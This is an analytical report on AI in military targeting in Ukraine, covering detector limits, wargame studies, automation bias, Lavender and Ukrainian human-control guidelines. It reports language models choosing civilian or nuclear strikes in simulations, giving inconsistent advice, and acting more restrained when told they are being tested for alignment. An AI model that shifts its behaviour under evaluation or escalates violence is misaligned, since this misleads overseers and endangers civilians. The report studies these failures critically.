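Error rates for equipment don't show how often a system misidentifies people. The cues that The Insider lists for the Hornet, including vehicle tracks, number plates and painted letters, all belong to vehicles. A farmer may wear a camouflage jacket, and a wounded soldier lying in a ditch can have the same outline as one lying in ambush.

A soldier can also stop being a lawful target within seconds, by dropping a rifle and raising both hands. To notice this, software has to interpret an action, which Kott told Breaking Defense is a step beyond recognising objects. It would also need a clear view, because when a whole person is 20 pixels tall, raised arms cover only a few pixels.

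Training labels also limit a detector, because it learns only the distinctions that people marked in its training images. In a test based on the Avengers Labs label "infantry", a box around a surrendering soldier would count as a correct detection. The software's recall could rise from 70 to 90 per cent without any improvement in recognising soldiers whom the law protects, and some of the additional soldiers it detected would be among them.

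The models in the European study did best at detecting people who covered at least 96 by 96 pixels, the only task on which any model passed 60 per cent on the stricter score. But the "person" class covered everyone, so the study did not test whether the models could tell soldiers from other people. A useful measurement would run the software on video of people surrendering, lying wounded or doing civilian work, and count how often it marked them as targets. The ministry's announcements contain no such figure, nor a separate detection rate for infantry. Yet drones often attack people, and enemy personnel made up a quarter of the 130,000 targets that DELTA verified as hit in two months of 2025.

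### The human baseline

Defenders of these systems reply that people also misidentify targets, so software should be judged by whether it does worse. They are right that people make such errors. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian decoys, such as fake rocket launchers, routinely trick Russian drone operators and artillery officers into wasting ammunition. It adds that machine vision has proved even easier to deceive, but gives no rate for either. Kostiv and colleagues warn that people who watch several video streams at once miss relevant activity, but they do not measure how much. *YOLOatr* calls recognition at 5 kilometres prohibitive for human vision, but does not measure human errors.

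None of these sources gives an error rate for human drone crews, so no published numbers support the claim that software is already more accurate than crews, or the claim that it is less accurate. A fair comparison would give crews and software the same footage and the same few seconds to judge it, and would count wrongly flagged civilians separately from missed tanks. Crews should also have the sources they normally use, such as radio reports and knowledge of the area, because their job isn't limited to identifying objects in a single frame.

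Kott argues that an army fighting for survival can't demand perfection, and that in many cases "20 percent is good enough, much better than nothing." This is persuasive for finding tanks, because a unit that detects one hidden tank in five is better off than one that detects none. But it doesn't justify the same tolerance for false positives, because without the false detection there would often be no attack, and the people in the wrongly flagged vehicle would be better off.

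Even if human crews and an image-recognition model had the same error rate, the model's mistakes would be more likely to repeat. Crews differ in experience and attention, so one may correctly identify a vehicle that another gets wrong. But thousands of drones can carry the same model. If it mistakes a certain kind of civilian lorry for a military one, every drone that encounters such a lorry in similar light is likely to make the same mistake until somebody notices and retrains the model.

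## Experiments that give language models targeting decisions

Researchers test how language models make targeting decisions by putting them in charge of fictional countries and recording what they choose. An image detector's errors can be counted by checking its output against labelled pictures, but there is no list of correct answers for decisions such as whether to bomb a port. In these experiments, public models sometimes choose unlawful targets from a list, and the same model often gives different answers to the same question. None of the experiments tests a system that Ukraine or Russia is known to use.

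This research began to grow quickly in 2024, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated clash between the United States and China.

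### A simulated air war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' code to study targeting. In each simulation, a single language model plays six fictional countries for 14 days. The simulation starts just after one country, Oceana, has launched surprise air and missile strikes on its neighbour Eastland. Each day, the countries act simultaneously, and each can send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 30. The model then writes a summary of the consequences, which all six countries receive the next day.

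Half the actions on the list are strikes. Five hit military targets such as an airbase, five hit "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or power station, and five hit civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through 30 simulations each, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

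The Civilian Target Rate is the average number of civilian strikes per simulation, not a proportion of all strikes. The Dual-use Target Rate is the same average for dual-use strikes.

Two more measures estimate civilian deaths. Drinkall gave each type of target a value by averaging the deaths in three especially deadly attacks on such targets between 2015 and 2024. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The mean measure averages these values over all the dual-use and civilian strikes a model chose. The maximum measure takes the highest value from each simulation and averages those. A simulation with one strike on each of these targets would have a mean of about 82 and a maximum of 210.

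The table gives Drinkall's main results for the choice of targets.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given day, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given day, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

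LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only two models with a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ clearly on dual-use strikes. LLaMA-3.1 also had the highest mean estimate of deaths per strike, 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Civilian strikes did not differ clearly by region, but Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each chose about one and a half times as many dual-use targets in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea.

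Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days can take 252 actions, not counting messages. LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4 per cent of that total, whereas choosing actions from the list at random would produce more than 40. The models therefore mostly avoided civilian targets, but an army could not rely on them to do so every time.

The rise over the 14 days is more worrying, because planning a campaign also takes many steps. Across all three models, the mean estimate of deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. The cause is unclear. The same model played all six countries, so each was responding to neighbours that were also becoming more violent.

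The list also described exactly what the models were hitting. The hospital's entry, for instance, noted that the strike would end emergency care in the area. The experiment therefore measures whether a model will choose a target it has been told is civilian, not whether it would detect that a building described as a barracks is now a school.

Drinkall acknowledges other limitations. The scenario has no random events, no uncertain intelligence, and no commander or lawyer who can reject a proposal. Half the listed options are strikes, which may encourage models to choose strikes. No human players faced the same choices, so it is not known whether officers would have done better.

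The death estimates are weaker evidence than the strike counts. They don't account for the time of day, population density or any warning given. The estimate of 210 deaths for a hospital depends heavily on one attack that killed 471 people, and the median of the three attacks is 100. The study is also inconsistent, giving a refugee camp a value of 86 in one list and 64 in another.

### Newer models and the law

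*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mostly newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models had to recommend a course of action in situations involving human shields, protected sites or facilities shared by soldiers and civilians. Three military lawyers wrote checklists for marking the answers. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints that its recommendations met.

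Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85. Three large models that anyone can download scored between 76 and 82 per cent, and three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31 and 39. Compressing the small models to save memory lowered their scores further. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 when the researchers stored its internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16.

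The lower scores matter for this war because CSIS found Russian developers adapting models from two of the families tested, Qwen and LLaMA. Military adaptation could raise or lower a model's accuracy on the law, so the scores are a reason to test the Russian versions but do not predict how they would perform.

Models that recommended something unlawful had usually not mentioned the legal constraint. Small models authorised strikes on hospitals without noting that hospitals are protected. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore be a partial remedy, and the study reports fewer violations when models reasoned this way before answering. Refusal rates were a poor guide to lawfulness. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8 per cent, yet Claude complied with the law more often. No model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet region.

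The three language models that did the marking, using the lawyers' checklists, were also being tested, and they finished first, second and fourth. The checklists leave less room for favouritism, but human markers would make the ranking more convincing.

### Deadlines and repeated questions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the game randomly made some moves more extreme. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

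GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a fixed final turn. This result is relevant to armies, which want these tools partly because commanders are short of time. But the deadline in Payne's games was the point at which the losing side would be defeated for good, which is different from having ten minutes to write a plan. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

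Jensen and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether a model gives the same advice twice. They expanded 151 nuclear-policy scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the country being advised and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models each answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

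All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

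Part of the inconsistency arose because the researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run and used a setting that lets a model vary its wording. A fielded system with a stricter setting would probably give more consistent answers, but it might repeat a bad one.

The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. On average across the models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the models' explanations cited them. But because answers varied by country, tests with invented countries may be a poor guide to the advice models would give Kyiv or Moscow.

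### Why there is no single hallucination rate

A model can also give bad advice because it has a fact wrong. A language model's measured hallucination rate depends on the questions, the sources the model can consult and how the tester treats "I don't know".

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions about Russian supply depots. One answers them all and gets 20 wrong. The other, more cautious model answers 60, gets 6 of those wrong and declines the rest. Its error rate is 6 per cent of all questions or 10 per cent of its answers. If the tester counts refusals as failures, its error rate is 46 per cent, more than twice the first model's 20 per cent.

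NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, questioned 11 chatbots in June 2025 about false claims spreading online that month. It reported a failure rate of 40 per cent, counting non-answers as failures. That is fair for a service people use to check the news, but an intelligence officer would need false answers and non-answers counted separately. A false answer may put a building on a target list, whereas an officer who gets no answer goes back to the reports.

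The amount of source material available matters just as much. Miklian asked five AI answer engines, which search for documents before they reply, about 28 conflicts and checked 5,460 answers against documented evidence. The less material the engines could find about a conflict, the more they invented, misattributed and miscounted. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is heavily documented overall, but questions about targets tend to concern specific, recent events with little documentation, such as the capture of a village the night before.

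More material does not help if it is false. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that the chatbot Grok wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as a photograph of a real arson attack. Full Fact tested claims that were already in dispute, so its examples do not give a general error rate either, but they show a risk for any system that feeds social media posts into military intelligence.

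### Khlaaf's 50 per cent

In March 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a safety engineer formerly at OpenAI, said that generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". This is the best-known number in the debate. *Key Questions on the Role of Technology in the Expanding Middle East* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026) includes her statement among its expert comments but gives no source for the number.

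Thirteen days later, in Amanpour and Company's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she said the figure applied to Maven, the American targeting platform that now includes Claude. She said an investigation two years earlier, which she did not name, had found accuracy as low as 30 per cent in some situations, and that the average was as low as 50. If the investigation dates from early 2024, it probably measured image recognition, because Claude was not hosted for classified work until November 2024, according to Drinkall's list of military contracts. In August, on Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she put the baseline accuracy and reliability of these systems at "30 to 60%", again without citing a source.

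The figure is therefore poor evidence about language models, and it does not match the 2026 results. None of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested scored near 50 per cent on legal compliance; each scored either below 40 or above 75. Compliance is not the same as factual accuracy, but the scores vary too widely for an average to mean much. Khlaaf's comparison with flipping a coin holds only for questions with two equally likely answers. A model that picked the right depot out of 200 half the time would do far better than chance, but would still be too unreliable to justify a strike on its answer alone.

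Her wider argument doesn't depend on the number. She says that models do badly in situations unlike their training data, which keep arising in war, and that general commercial models are less accurate at military tasks than models built for them. She also warns that an enemy could plant documents in the public data these models learn from. She had already made a similar case in a paper with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, which Defense One covered in *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024).

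She told Democracy Now! that in Gaza, a language model translating intercepted Arabic for the Israeli military had mistaken a word like "payment" for "payload", and that people had ended up on a target list as a result. Somebody caught the mistake, but an experiment like Drinkall's would not have detected it, because the model had not been asked to choose a target.

### Narrower jobs and checked sources

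Probasco and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with armies using language models for decision support, but they want commanders to ask about a system's scope, data and users.

They recommend limiting a language model to a defined set of tested tasks. They are wary of the all-purpose "battle buddy", which identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends orders to a drone in a single conversation. Its users are likely to give it jobs it hasn't been tested on because it talks like a colleague. Ukraine's prototype Marichka would need a separate test for each of its planned jobs.

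They also want extra scrutiny of any system that makes predictions, unless it relies on well-understood physics. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but even perfect data would leave some uncertainty about where an enemy commander will move next. A commander should ask how the developers collected their data, how often they update it and whether it supports the system's conclusions. The commander should also ask how well the operator and the machine perform together, including whether the operator understands what the output means.

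Supporters of these systems expect them to reduce human error. In an interview for Amanpour and Company, Hari Sreenivasan presented Khlaaf with the industry's argument that better intelligence tools could find purely military targets and reduce civilian harm. Khlaaf replied that companies are really selling speed, and that speed combined with low accuracy could amount to "a high tech version of carpet bombing".

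The supporters' case is strongest when the model has a narrow task and its sources have been checked. Before a strike, a model could compare the target file with current maps and lists of schools and hospitals, then flag any conflicting entry for the officer to read. This could prevent a strike on a school, and checking a false alarm would take a few minutes. Probasco and colleagues describe an American research programme with a similar aim that uses software to challenge intelligence analysts' conclusions.

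Miklian's results give this some support because the engines invented less when they had more information. But a list of schools that nobody has updated since the fighting began would give false reassurance, and an officer might stop checking once the software found no conflict. None of these studies compares officers with and without such a tool, so the claim that it would reduce human error is plausible but untested.

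### From a simulation to a headquarters

Results from one simulation do not carry over well even to another simulation. Gemini-2.5 chose the fewest civilian targets in Drinkall's air war, but Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that deliberately started an all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. The model versions and the tests both differed, so the comparison can't show which explains the change. Either way, an army that bought a model based on one ranking could find that it behaves much worse than expected.

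Giving models a fixed list of options also excludes much of the advice a real adviser could give. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. Most of these answers combined existing options or attached conditions, such as negotiating while keeping a threat in reserve. A model used in a headquarters could propose such a combination without being limited to a list, or recommend another reconnaissance flight.

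Models also answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 combinations of factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, ten times each. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one added sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models.

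The sentence also changed which factor most influenced the scores. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. Telling a model that it is in a safety test could therefore make it look more restrained than it would be in use.

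The experiments are most useful as warnings that a model can choose a hospital from a list, change its advice between runs or overlook a legal limit. A buyer can check for each of these failures. The experiments can't show how often a fielded system would fail in these ways, because its instructions, documents and software all affect its answers, and its users decide which answers to act on. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs its own independent evaluation. For Marichka, that could mean running the finished version many times on decisions that real brigades have already faced, without wording that reveals it is a test.

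## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

Armies that use AI in targeting usually say that a person makes the final decision. The officers who presented Marichka said so, as has the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre. This is a safeguard only if that person can tell good advice from bad. In experiments, people have often followed wrong advice, especially when they were unsure of their own answer and had only a few seconds to decide. Military participants have done better in some of these tests, though they also rejected correct advice.

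People who check a machine's advice can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias includes acting on bad advice and doing nothing because no alert appeared. In targeting, it can lead to civilian deaths. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgment, which can leave an enemy gun firing.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

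*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with 10 seconds for each easier one and 7 for each harder one. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

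Participants changed their first answer 23 per cent of the time. There were only two possible answers, so random advice would match a participant's first answer about half the time and give no reason to change it. Participants therefore probably gave way in nearly half the cases where the adviser disagreed with them. Some of those changes were improvements, since the advice was often right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among those who knew a little and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Skill at the task helped people to resist the advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage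 points. Harder rounds raised it by about three and a half percentage points, but they gave people less time and also obscured the aircraft more, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and civilians about 18 per cent.

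The study cautiously suggests that military training may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is a poor measure of distrust because, judging by the number of rounds counted, it appears to include those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues cite a clearer case of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew,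 under extreme stress, rejected that output.

### When people cannot check for themselves

Civilian participants deferred to the machine far more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They saw eight aerial images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it had warned them that it could be wrong.

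When the robot disagreed, participants in the first experiment (135 people) reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second experiment (423 people), participants reversed 67 per cent of the time after such disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. A talking humanoid was hardly more persuasive than a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. People who reversed had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept it, and those who thought the robot intelligent were more likely to reverse.

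The task did not resemble real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. Participants could not look at the marked image again, so deferring to a second opinion was not foolish. But a drone operator with a blurred picture and a failing link may be in a similar position.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to a drone operator's work. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a drone in poor visibility. As each object came into view, an aiming mark appeared over it, red if the AI judged it a target and blue if not. The participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button. With a fast AI, they were right 87 per cent of the time when its colour was correct and 50 per cent when it was wrong. With a slower AI that gave them a moment to look first, they were right 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The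 slower AI was also more accurate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the delay.

Adding more people did not fully solve the problem. When Baker and colleagues combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight, the teams were right only 74 per cent of the time when the fast AI was wrong, because the same false colour had misled many members. With the slower AI, teams of eight reached 100 per cent. A second or third officer who signs off after seeing only the same box on the same video may therefore add less protection than expected.

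Experience only partly protects people from a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

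Software with a good record can make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found more automation bias with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A better detector makes fewer mistakes, but its operator may become worse at catching the ones that remain.

### Tired sailors and reluctant officers

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 36 active-duty American personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats such as mines. They did this four times during 24 hours without sleep, three of them with software that circled possible targets. They accepted between 21 and 27 per cent of the false circles and rejected between 17 and 22 per cent of the correct ones, and neither rate clearly rose as they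 tired.

By the last session, participants were more confident in their false alarms, and their confidence had become a poorer guide to whether they were right. A commander who asks an exhausted operator "are you sure?" may therefore get a less useful answer than at the start of the shift. The results may understate the effect of fatigue, because participants had had the most practice by the time they were most tired. They also had up to three hours for each search, whereas a drone crew may have seconds.

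*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides the strongest evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a machine proposes. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

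These participants are much closer to the people who approve strikes than students or survey respondents are. But their reluctance to accept advice doesn't show that they are good at finding errors. An officer who rejected one in five recommendations at random would look sceptical and still approve four-fifths of the mistaken ones. Participants also knew that nobody would die and that researchers would see their answers. An explanation that makes officers more willing to accept advice helps only when the advice is right.

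Advice can also change what people think is acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. The proportion who changed was almost the same with the robot as with the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answers just because they were asked again. But a judgment about proportionality that changes this easily is a weak safeguard if the same software proposes both the target and the argument for hitting it.

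### Conditions in Ukraine

No published experiment reproduces the work of a Ukrainian drone crew, but crews face several conditions similar to those in which people did badly in experiments. A Hornet operator has roughly 5 to 18 seconds between lock-on and impact, and one soldier said that a target the AI has boxed may be too far away for a person to see. "Jack", who programs AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels wide. The operator is looking through the same camera, so the targets that the software is most likely to get wrong are also the hardest for the operator to check.

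Not all Ukrainian crews trust the software. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. Operators therefore have reason to keep searching the whole image instead of waiting for the software to mark a target. But neither this officer nor the others quoted in the article said how long they spend checking a suggestion or how often they reject one, which would be the most useful evidence about human control in this war.

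Workload in headquarters is just as hard to judge. Avengers reportedly makes 12,000 detections a week, an average of one every 50 seconds around the clock. A single analyst would have 50 seconds to check each one, while 20 analysts on duty at once would have about 17 minutes. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" AI recommendations. This is plausible, but the article gives no staffing numbers or approval rates to show that it is happening.

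Plans for drone swarms would give each operator more to check. Ukrainian developers want a few people to direct dozens or hundreds of drones, according to *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality*, an AFP report in Kyiv Post. Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, says it has used an early version of such a system in combat since April 2024. Either pilots take over the drones near the target, or operators select targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, said the technology could not be trusted to decide "what's a valid target".

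That division of labour gets harder to maintain as the swarm grows. If 30 drones each find a possible target within the same two minutes, one operator has four seconds for each. The operator also has to remember which drones have been reliable. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a "pull-down effect", in which distrust of one drone spreads to the whole group. Experienced pilots could still tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, but Ukraine wants automation partly so it can use people with less training.

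### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried checks comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to rate how likely people were to be militants. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, summarises the reports as saying that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign and that many operators approved its suggestions "in as little as 20 seconds".

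The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. JUSTICE, a legal magazine, states that only a commander in the Israeli military can make the final decision to use force. But a commander can make that decision in 20 seconds, so this rule does not guarantee an independent examination of the target.

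Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. The original sources had inside knowledge, but their names and the approval logs are not public, and the military has an interest in denying their account. The length of the checks therefore remains in dispute.

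The disagreement also affects the remedy. Better training in automation bias might help if officers trusted Lavender too much, but not if their commanders had decided to accept a known share of errors. In that case, officers who approved names quickly were following policy. Saving time would have been a strong incentive for such a policy. One officer could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 4,600 shifts at an hour each.

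Lavender is an imperfect comparison for Ukraine because it rated named people. An officer can check such a rating only against the intelligence behind it, but can compare a box around a truck with the picture. The volume of attacks may be the larger concern. According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), decision-support systems also let an army find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. Civilian deaths could then rise even if officers checked every target properly.

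### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs information beyond the picture the software has already assessed, and Ukrainian guidance recommends a second source. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only on request. But participants in their experiments, and in Horowitz and Kahn's, chose an answer before seeing the advice and often abandoned it anyway. Deciding first is unlikely to be enough when reviewers have nothing to check the AI's advice against.

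The reviewer also needs time to use that information. The Cipher Brief proposes a cap on the number of priority alerts each person can receive in a given period. This would protect the quality of each check, but commanders would have to accept that some real targets would escape before anyone reviewed them.

Operators need the authority to refuse a strike in practice as well as in the rules. A junior operator who expects a reprimand for letting a truck go has less authority than the manual suggests, and Ukraine's points system rewards units for confirmed hits but not for holding back. A late refusal also has no effect if the drone attacks by default when nobody answers, as The Insider says the Hornet does after losing contact.

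Finally, armies have to record and study the cases where reviewers reject the software's advice. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates close to 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign, and auditing how often people overrule the software. The approval rate has to be read alongside the software's precision. If 95 of every 100 flags are right, a perfect reviewer approves 95 and is hard to distinguish from a careless one. If only 15 are right, as in the earlier example of a town road, approving 95 would be disastrous. An army could test its reviewers more directly by including known false targets in training exercises and counting how many they catch.

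### The cost of waiting

Many Ukrainian soldiers would object that a slow check can also kill people. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and that evacuating a wounded soldier can take one to three days. Crews who must stay near the front to keep a good video link are exposed for longer. If they hesitate over a gun that is already firing, its next shell may hit their own side. Andrii Lebedenko told AFP that drone swarms were mainly meant to save soldiers' lives (Kyiv Post).

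The argument for letting a weapon attack without human approval is strongest for air defence. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack. In a mass raid, waiting for approvals could let through drones that kill soldiers and civilians, while a mistaken interception would usually destroy only another unmanned aircraft. This is safe only while there are no crewed aircraft in the area. The Patriot batteries in Iraq also had to react within seconds, and they killed three allied airmen.

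The case for deciding quickly is weaker for attacks on vehicles far behind the front. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, but a drone with enough fuel and a working link can follow it while the operator looks again. If the truck is carrying ammunition and escapes, that ammunition may kill Ukrainian soldiers the next day. The operator has to weigh that risk against the chance that the truck is carrying bread rather than ammunition.

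The Cipher Brief recommends keeping human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions and allowing supervised autonomy for fast defensive ones. A drone searching a road for targets under jamming fits neither category well. Its operator may have only seconds to decide, as in air defence, because the link could fail, but the targeted vehicle may be carrying a family.

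## Written rules on who may approve a strike

Under guidelines in a December 2025 booklet for Ukrainian soldiers, a hunting drone that loses its link should switch to a safe mode instead of choosing a target by itself. But the booklet is advice, and much of it is not binding. Ukrainian officials say that people approve strikes, and journalists have reported a defence ministry ban on full autonomy, but no text of that ban appears to be public. The law of war requires both armies to verify their targets, though it has no explicit rule that a person must approve each one.

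### Ukraine's guidelines on unmanned systems

Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians* describes how Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation, trains Ukrainian soldiers in the law of war. Two legal scholars and two lawyers from the command of the Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military, wrote Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*. The defence ministry's legal department advised them but did not issue the text, which only recommends that soldiers study and apply it. Geneva Call lists it as training material on its *Resources* page.

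Parts of the booklet restate law that already binds soldiers, including the Geneva Conventions, Ukraine's Criminal Code and a 2017 defence ministry instruction on humanitarian law. A drone operator who attacks a surrendering soldier breaks the law whether or not the operator has read the booklet. Skipping a recommended second check is illegal only if the check was feasible and the law required it.

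The guidelines define an autonomous unmanned system as one that, once activated, can detect, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention, within limits that people set in advance. The Ukrainian version, Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), makes it clearer that such a system need not use AI. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a drone with these capabilities counts as autonomous even on a flight where an operator confirms every target. A drone with simple terminal guidance doesn't count, because it can't select a target.

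Decisions to attack with an autonomous system "must remain under meaningful human control", which covers both the choice of target and the moment of the strike. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, since nobody controls either when a system selects and strikes without further human action. One way to reconcile them is to keep a person on the loop, who lets the software choose and stops it if it chooses badly. This would fit the guidelines' recommendation to use autonomous systems only where people know how many civilians are present, can watch continuously and are technically able to intervene. The checklist at the back is stricter. It requires a person in the loop, because the operator "retains final decision on engagement".

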